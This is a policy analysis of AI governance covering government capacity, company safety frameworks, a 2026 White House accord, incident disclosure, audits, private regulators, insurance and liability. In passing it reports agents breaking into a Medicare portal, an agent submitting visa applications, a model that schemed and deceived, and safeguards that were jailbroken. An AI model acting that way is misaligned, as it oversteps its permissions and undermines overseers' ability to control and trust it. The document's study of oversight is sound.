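DellaVigna and colleagues then asked city officials what would help them adopt successful messages. The officials ranked priority from decision-makers first, ahead of staff and money, and ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

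This evidence supports the conclusion of the argument from seriousness better than its reasoning. Advice was clearly not the main limit in these cities. But leaders had agreed to test the messages and then failed to make anyone responsible for using the results. They had not refused to act because of donors, opponents or ideology. The failure was partly a lack of seriousness, since they gave the work little priority, and partly a lack of administrative capacity. A leader who cares about AI risk could fail in the same way by asking for excellent advice without having an office to carry it out.

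Both studies probably overstate how readily a government would act on advice about AI oversight, because oversight costs far more than a letter and has rich opponents. The mayors also heard the evidence from their own national association, which was working with well-known universities. A minister may reasonably be more suspicious of advice about AI companies when it comes from a model that one of those companies built.

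AI could do better than these experiments in other ways. The instructor in Brazil avoided giving firm answers to mayors who asked, say, whether emails would work as well as letters. A good AI adviser could work through the question for a particular town. It could also do some of the work that the American cities never assigned to anyone, such as drafting the message, scheduling it and preparing the approvals. The officials rated such practical support much higher than better evidence. AI might therefore help governments more by making decisions easier to carry out than by making advice more accurate, at least where leaders have no strong objection.

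### Accuracy times will

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how advice and will combine. Suppose a government makes a good decision when its advice is right and it acts on that advice. If *a* is the chance that the advice is right and *w* is the chance that leaders act on it, the chance of a good decision is *a* × *w*. Suppose *a* starts at 0.6 and *w* at 0.1. This value of *w* is a little below the one in seven from Brazil because AI oversight is harder than sending letters.

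Better advice that raised *a* to 0.9 would lift the result from 0.06 to 0.09, and even perfect advice could not lift it above 0.10. Raising *w* to 0.5 with the same advice would lift the result to 0.30. Will is the tighter limit here because it has much more room to grow.

But this does not prove that will must come first. The two numbers are multiplied, so a government that improves both ends up at 0.45 whichever it improves first, and it may be sensible to start with the easier one. The example also treats the numbers as independent, while Shulman argues that trusted advice would make leaders readier to act. For better advice alone to match the gain from more will, it would have to raise *w* from 0.1 to about 0.33. The studies of mayors and cities give little reason to expect such a large effect from evidence alone, though neither tested advice that the public could see and trust.

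The example also leaves out what happens when leaders act on wrong advice. The next table assumes that they are equally likely to act on right and wrong advice, and that a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good.

| | Acts on right advice | Acts on wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*a* = 0.6, *w* = 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Better advice (*a* = 0.9, *w* = 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
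| More will (*a* = 0.6, *w* = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Both (*a* = 0.9, *w* = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The advantage of will has almost disappeared. If a wrong action did twice as much harm as a right one did good, more will alone would leave the government worse off than before, at −0.10, while better advice would bring it to 0.07. A determined government with poor advice can do a lot of damage, and some people would call the American ban on Anthropic's models an example. Leaders can undo a bad budget more easily than a bad war, so accuracy deserves more weight the harder a decision is to reverse.

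### Will the tools arrive in time?

Good AI advisers would be little use if they arrived after the most important decisions. 80,000 Hours warns that anyone who waits for companies to build them may get them only once AI can match people at most work. Inventions often sit unused for years. The technology behind the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 was proven by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Companies will build forecasting tools for financial traders without encouragement, but they have much less reason to build tools that predict the effects of a safety rule.

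Governments also need time to find out whether an AI adviser deserves trust. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* proposes that AI advisers should earn respect by demonstrating good judgment. This seems right, but it is slow. If an adviser predicts a policy's effects over one year, the government must wait a year to score its first prediction. By then much stronger models would be available, and the government would want to replace the adviser it had just tested. Finnveden suggests training a capable model only on old data, then asking it about later events whose outcomes are already known. A government could then score years of forecasts in days, if no later information had leaked into the training data.

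Officials then have to start using the adviser. A reader of Forethought's paper on the adoption gap doubted that it would be enough for outside groups to keep tools ready for an emergency, because the government would still have to adopt them during the crisis, which might take as long as building its own. Goldhaber, who is hopeful overall, worries that trustworthy advisers will take longer to build than merely clever ones.

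Governments also take years to become serious. If building a trusted AI adviser and building the will to use it each took two years, doing one after the other would take four years and doing both at once would take two. A short timetable is therefore a reason to work on both at once, unless the money for one would clearly do more good spent on the other.

The American cities suggest beginning with something the government already does. Most governments review national risks and publish a budget on a fixed schedule. A legislature could require the office that runs the risk review to put its main questions about AI to models from several companies and publish the answers with its own experts' view. The minister would have to reply in writing within 60 days. Finnveden notes that people accept a new method more easily before they know it will contradict them, so legislators should agree on the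 questions and the models before anyone has seen an answer.

Ministers could still reject the advice, but they would have to do so in writing. Their replies would also provide the missing record of how a government treats unwelcome advice, and after a few years anyone could count how often it had acted on that advice.

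## Can AI companies police themselves?

While governments build their capacity, AI companies still make most of the decisions about the safety of their own frontier models. The leading developers have had written rules for these decisions since 2023 or 2024, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that outsiders would check their controls. Companies know their own models best and can act within hours, without having to hire staff or wait for a vote. But they also earn money from releasing the models they are judging.

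### How the companies' rules work

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The details differ, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The company names severe dangers and sets a capability threshold for each, meaning a level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology, for example, covers a model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.
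2. Staff test the model against the thresholds during training and before release, sometimes with outside experts.
3. If the model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.
4. Senior managers decide whether to release the model, and usually publish a summary of the tests.
5. After release, staff watch for misuse and misbehaviour. The company may disclose incidents and warn its competitors.

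A company's own safety procedure can make it do more than it otherwise would. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but each company still chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results.

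A company can also change its own safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, and both were reluctant to take precautions that their competitors did not. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to disclose any such change publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if adequate safeguards were not ready.

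### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed an earlier set of commitments in 2023, are not on the list.

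*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, and should keep it from hacking into systems. A separate internal team should check that those controls work, and an external auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

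Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by the end of December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

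Little is known about how the government will monitor any of this. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, runs a working group with the National Cyber Director on the accord. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks with Anthropic, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force has until about mid-February to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

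The accord may be slightly easier to enforce than it looks. One of the task force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the FTC, which has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. The agency could try the same argument against a company that announced an external audit and then obstructed it. It would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and would need evidence from inside the company.

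### What happened to the 2023 promises

President Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has an insider-threat programme. Two researchers scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

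The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the Commerce Department.

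These figures are too low in some respects and too high in others. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The highest-scoring commitment was to mark AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks only because they made no models that generate either. Without that commitment, the average would fall below 50 percent. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since companies may have been doing the same things already. An earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review, based mainly on the first signatories' own answers, likewise found progress on testing and watermarks but less on sharing information.

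The study covers five of the six companies that signed in 2026, and those five averaged about 71 percent. That is a reason to expect better compliance this time, at least on promises that are easy to keep in public.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 6 companies |
| Main promises | Test models, protect weights, mark AI content, report publicly | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, a board committee |
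| Check on compliance | None | The auditor and the board committee |
| Who learns the results | The public, for model reports | The board; none of the four layers requires publication |
| Dates | Companies said they would start at once | December 2026 and January 2027 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the 2023 commitments included no way to monitor them, and recommended precise promises that the public could verify. The 2026 accord provides for an auditor to check compliance, but outsiders may never see what the auditor finds. Researchers scoring the six companies in 2028 could probably confirm that each had an auditor and a committee, but they would learn little from this about whether the companies' models were under control.

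### What Anthropic's restraint cost

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best evidence that a company will give up sales for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

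Anthropic's two-month delay gave its competitors a real chance to catch up. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by nearly half in that time (2^(2/3.6) ≈ 1.47). The delay also benefited the company, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is very good publicity. But the concern had some basis. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

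The June release is less reassuring. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days, and the government's export ban followed. Anthropic had decided on its own that the safeguards were good enough, and no law required outside approval. The two decisions show that Anthropic would accept a two-month delay when its competitors had nothing clearly better on sale, but not what it would do if the safeguards needed a year or if OpenAI had released an equally capable model in May.

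OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues report. He spoke on the day of the White House signing, when caution was unusually good for a company's image.

### Nineteen incidents, mostly late

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. It published six of them on 16 September, the first under what *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) calls a new disclosure framework. OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Publishing so many cases embarrasses the company, and no American law forced it to publish most of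 them.

OpenAI did much worse on promptness. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the four cases it added in October as "critical", but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The late notice to Australia fits this pattern. A company that would be embarrassed by an incident has little reason to improve its monitoring unless someone else might find the incident first.

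The number of disclosures is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's agents are. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents too, and a developer that never searches its logs would have nothing to report. If customers and officials punish companies for each incident they admit, companies will search less thoroughly. Punishing delay makes more sense. The Super Intelligence Force took roughly this position in October, when it warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) traces the force's demand for reports to an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

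OpenAI itself does not think voluntary measures are enough. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) calls for mandatory government evaluations and annual audits, and a duty to report critical incidents. This is partly an admission against OpenAI's own interest, but the proposals would also suit the company. The government could test a model but not block it, federal law would override state laws on the same risks, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The duty to report would apply to "deployed models", so it might not have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal 17 days after the paper was published, because that agent was not a public product.

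### Why caution is hard to keep up alone

Suppose developers A and B have equally good models. Each can release now or wait three months to finish its safety work. The numbers are illustrative profits in hundreds of millions of dollars.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 12 |
| A releases now | A gets 12, B gets 1 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

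Both companies do better if both wait than if both release now, because accidents and rushed products hurt the whole market. But if B waits, A gets 12 by releasing now and only 10 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 5 by releasing too and only 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing now whatever B does, and so does B. They end up with 5 each when they could have had 10. One company's good intentions don't help much, since a cautious company loses most of its market and the public gets the rushed model anyway.

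Now suppose that a company that releases too early can expect to pay for it.

| Expected cost of releasing early | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Less than $200 million | Both release now |
| $200 million to $400 million | Each waits if it expects the other to wait |
| More than $400 million | Both wait, whatever they expect |

In the middle range, what each company does depends on whether it trusts the other to be cautious. A public pact could build that trust, and so could auditors who confirm that the other company is doing its tests. Below $200 million, a pact makes no difference.

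Reputation gives AI companies some reason to prevent harm, since a bank, for example, may drop a supplier whose agents break into other people's systems. But customers react only to harm they learn about, and the victims, such as the Australian government, are often not customers. Liability would make the company pay for harm to these victims, if courts can establish who was responsible.

The value of a legal threat is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company will have to pay it. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is half a percent of the $200 million needed here, even if the state catches every violation. EU law allows a fine of about $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, which would be enough if the chance of paying it were above 13 percent. That chance depends on whether the EU AI Office has people who can recognise inadequate tests,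 so a company's self-restraint depends partly on the government's technical capacity.

In Washington the threat is harder to judge. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The June export ban showed that the government can impose a cost of far more than $400 million, but nobody outside the government knew what had triggered the ban. A company that can't tell which conduct brings a penalty has a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, but less reason to finish its safety tests.

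The game is also too pessimistic in one way, because real companies meet again with every new model. If A rushes now and B then rushes in every later round, A gains 2 once and loses 5 in each round after that. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of another similar round is at least two in seven, or about 29 percent. But the threat of retaliation works only if B can see that A rushed, and skipped tests are easy to hide. The threat also fails if one company expects to gain a lead so large that later rounds won't matter, as some developers hope to do with AI that speeds up AI research. It would also fail if a third developer never joined the pact.

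### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear utilities have policed one another for more than 45 years. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The utilities feared that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*.

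About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers borrowed from other utilities. They watch the operators at work, examine how managers deal with problems, and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades secret from the public, but its president presented them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. INPO also studies mishaps at one plant and sends the lessons to all the others.

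American reactors went from producing less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90 percent in the early 2000s, partly because they broke down less often. Stricter federal rules and new owners also contributed, so INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. Both INPO and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also failed to notice acid eating almost through the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio until workers found the hole in 2002.

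Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the company's leaders did little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left in early 1988. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the government had made their failure extremely expensive by closing the plant, which stayed shut for about two years.

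The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had around 3,000 staff, inspectors based permanently at the plants, and the power to close any plant. Utilities also knew that they could expect more federal rules if the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), failed. In the 1980s the NRC held back from writing detailed rules on training because INPO was already accrediting the utilities' programmes. The NRC could also read INPO's plant reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let it keep them from the public. Secrecy encouraged plants to be frank, and it was less dangerous because a regulator with the power to close plants could still see the reports.

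AI developers could copy INPO's methods more easily than they could recreate the conditions it worked in. Most utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so a careful utility did not lose customers to a careless one. In the game above, this corresponds to a reward for releasing first that is close to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and neither would want the other's engineers examining how it trains its models. A body with its own permanent inspectors could avoid sharing this information between competitors, but it would have to hire from the same small pool of people that AISI and the EU AI Office hire from.

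The six signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and an easy next step would be a shared system of grades, presented to all six boards. Filling the NRC's role would be much harder. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can force a model off the market, but its small testing centre has no inspectors stationed at the companies to tell it when to do so.

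## Could auditors, private regulators, insurers and courts do the state's work?

A government without enough inspectors could rely on private governance, which is oversight by non-state bodies such as auditors, certifiers or insurers, with or without a state licence. A private tester can pay its staff more than a government can, and Winter and Bullock expect private bodies to adopt AI tools more easily than agencies do. Companies usually pay for the work, so no parliament has to vote for the money every year. But a company that pays for a check would like to pass it, so each scheme needs some way to keep the checker honest.

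### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, want governments to choose the goals of AI regulation and license private companies to work out the methods. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Their most detailed example concerns models that could help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
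2. A government expert group writes the standard, such as high confidence that skilled attackers cannot get a model to help terrorists make certain toxins.
3. Testing companies apply for licences and show the experts their methods.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed tester and pays it. The tester attacks the model, and the government can authorise it to impose requirements and collect fines.
5. The government audits the testers, and can suspend or revoke the licence of one that does poor work.

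The testers compete on price and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because the licence fixes that. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, included the same restriction. Hadfield and Clark hope the competition will draw investment into testing technology, which they think governments are bad at inventing.

Licensing private regulators works best when the government can measure results. It can count the crashes of self-driving cars and take the licence from a regulator whose clients crash too often. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a stricter regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance. After five years, the lax regulator would have about a 95 percent chance of a clean record (0.99⁵), compared with 99.5 percent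 for the strict one. Their records would probably look the same, so the government would have to judge their methods instead, which requires the kind of experts it was already short of.

Frontier AI may also have too few companies to support a market for private regulators. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government supervising five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, which would greatly reduce its work in areas such as AI used in hiring. But only six companies signed the White House accord in September. If a tester needs at least two clients to survive losing one, there is room for three testers, and supervising three testers properly may be little easier than supervising six developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with two or three developers would struggle, and that their model cannot create political will where a government has none.

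### Ball's bargain

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer that joined one would have to meet its standards and pass an audit every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer under tort law, which compensates people for injuries and damage.

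The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also stay liable for harm from its own use of a model. OpenAI could not have used this protection in the Medicare case, because the agent that broke into the portal was internal.

Under Ball's proposal, if a certifier ignores one developer's failures, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection. Developers then have a reason to avoid a certifier known for being lenient. He calls this a blunt instrument, and the problem is worse when there are fewer developers. If revoking one licence would expose half the American industry to lawsuits, the commission might well decide not to do it.

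Ball's case against relying on lawsuits is stronger. Only about half of what American defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85 percent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so they set no precedent. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, a Chinese AI agent built partly on an Anthropic model. Someone harmed by Manus would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, even if Anthropic had done little wrong.

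Ball also compares AI with the telephone and electricity, whose suppliers aren't liable for crimes their customers commit. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI developers already screen requests for signs of misuse, while a power company cannot tell what a customer is doing with its electricity. Ball himself notes that many of these suppliers are heavily regulated.

Another difficulty with the bargain is that the shield is worth only as much to a developer as the lawsuits it blocks. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $5 million a year will not spend $20 million on certification, so few developers would join until the courts gave them reason to fear larger claims. The shield would also leave victims able to sue only the person who misused the model, who may have no money. Ball suggests that the full shield could end above a threshold such as $500 million of damage,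 which would keep some legal pressure on developers to prevent the worst accidents.

### What legislatures made of it

American bills call the private checkers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The first version of California's SB 813 was close to Ball's bargain. The attorney general would have licensed certifiers for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators replaced the attorney general with a new commission and removed the presumption in the same amendment, then later dropped the commission too (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

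The governor signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. The law appropriates no money for this work and doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, the fact that a developer was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

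The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still opposed the weakened bill. It reasonably objected that an IVO would need no minimum experience, record of similar work or recognised accreditation, yet a state designation would make it look credible to customers and juries. The group also feared that companies would feel they had to buy audits to defend themselves in court. That pressure might be the law's most useful effect, since the law gives developers no other reason to take part.

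Virginia did the same. Its bill would at first have created state licences for IVOs (Virginia Public Access Project, *SB384*, 2026), but legislators turned it into a study, due by November 2026, and passed it by 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. The vote counts come from Fathom (2026), a group that promotes IVOs and had Ball as a fellow when he wrote his proposal.

In Congress, the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 was much more demanding. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's testing centre would license the IVOs. Large developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year, and again whenever the centre's director asked, and the director would get the reports. The draft would also give the centre $100 million a year and special hiring powers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes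 Federal AI Governance Framework*. The most serious American plan for private checks would therefore also increase the budget of the public office overseeing them tenfold.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also calls for independent audits, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI backed the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved that summer had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

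### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and passed the legislature's two chambers by 110 to 0 and 52 to 5, MeriTalk SLG reports. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

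Each developer will hire its own auditor. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, must have access to all the material it needs, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, which mainly requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. Since the developer writes the framework, promising little in it may make the audit easier to pass. The federal draft would have closed this gap by having auditors also judge whether the framework was adequate. Judging adequacy is much harder, and an ordinary accounting firm could not do it alone.

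The people best qualified to audit advanced AI work at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities and deception. METR grew out of a research centre founded by a former OpenAI researcher, and METR's own founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. These auditors have depended on AI companies for access. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. A legal right to the material they need would strengthen auditors' position considerably.

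Good access does not give an evaluator any power over the result. According to Anthropic's own 2025 account of Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised against releasing an early version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version. The company apparently took the advice seriously, but it had no obligation to do so.

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. If audits were compulsory, organisations like METR could earn a steady income from the companies they judge. They might need that income to grow, but it could reduce the independence that makes their results worth reading.

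### When the audited company pays

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of how private oversight can fail. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to pay investors back, and since the 1970s the seller of a bond has usually paid for its grade. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the commission that investigated the financial crisis for the US government. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight.

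Bad models of the housing market also contributed, so the crisis alone doesn't prove that payment distorted the grades. An older episode is better evidence. Moody's began charging sellers in 1970 and its rival S&P in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared bonds that both had rated and found that Moody's gave higher grades during the years when only Moody's charged sellers. The difference disappeared once S&P charged them too.

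SB 813 lets a developer pay an independent verification organization (IVO) at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a pass. An auditor could still fear losing next year's contract, especially if there are only six possible clients.

In an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors would report pollution more accurately if factories didn't choose or pay them. When factories did choose and pay their auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the true figure was 59 percent. For half the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely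 that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Illinois could copy most of Gujarat's system by collecting the fees and choosing the auditors itself. Rechecking the auditors' results would be harder, because few people can repeat a test of whether a model deceives its supervisors, whereas Gujarat had engineering institutes that could measure smoke. But the state would need to recheck only a sample, so a handful of competent testers might be enough to keep several auditing firms honest.

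### What insurance can price

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to assess risk accurately, because it loses its own money when it underestimates a risk. The developer or a business using AI pays a premium based on the expected losses plus the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer checks the customer's safeguards and charges less if they are good, so being safe saves the customer money every year if the premium reflects the risk. After an accident, the insurer pays the claim and may raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy.

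This stops working when an accident could cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, and faces both of these risks:

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Chance per year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost to everyone | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected cost to the developer | $100 million | $50 million |
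| Developer's gain from halving the risk | $50 million | $25 million |
| Everyone's gain from halving the risk | $50 million | $500 million |

If halving either risk costs $40 million a year, the developer will pay to halve the risk of ordinary accidents but not of catastrophes, although halving the risk of catastrophes is worth ten times as much to society. Buying $50 billion of insurance wouldn't change this, because the insurer would also ignore the $950 billion of losses above that limit. The developer would save enough on premiums to pay for the safeguard only if the law required at least $80 billion of insurance.

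Private insurers are unlikely to offer that much coverage for a risk nobody can estimate. The best-known scheme for covering disasters of this type is the one for American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. AI developers could share costs in the same way, which would give them a financial reason to watch each other's safety. But $16 billion is a fifth of what the example requires, and Congress had to create the scheme.

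Insurers also worry about many small losses happening at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If all the businesses use the same model and the losses come from a single flaw that hits them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year out of a hundred. The average annual payout is the same, but a $10 billion year could bankrupt the insurer.

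The AI insurance now on sale mostly protects businesses that use AI, and it falls far short of covering the worst harm a frontier developer could cause by mistake. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI errors such as a chatbot's false statements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits, which makes it a sort of private regulator.

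Other insurers have been taking steps to exclude AI losses. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, produced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, starting in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them yet. A business with an exclusion has to bear the excluded losses itself, which may make it more careful. But it can't learn from an exclusion which safeguards would help, as it might from a detailed price list.

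### What courts can add

Lawsuits require the state to provide courts and clear law, but not licences or inspectors. The victim pays for the case, or a lawyer does in return for a share of any winnings, and a judge or jury examines the developer's conduct after the harm. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability makes this easier because it applies however careful the developer was. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its producer strictly liable for defects.

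Lawsuits don't help a victim who doesn't know what happened. The Australian government learned who had broken into its Medicare portal only because OpenAI told it. A duty to report incidents therefore makes lawsuits more effective and also helps regulators.

Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, proposes a partial answer to the problem of catastrophes: strict liability for certain harms, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been enormous, while the developer can still pay. In the example above, the developer ignores $950 million a year of expected harm. If the same carelessness also causes ten small accidents a year, courts could make the developer account for that harm by adding $95 million to the damages for each accident. Bullock considers Weil's proposal compatible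 with building public capacity.

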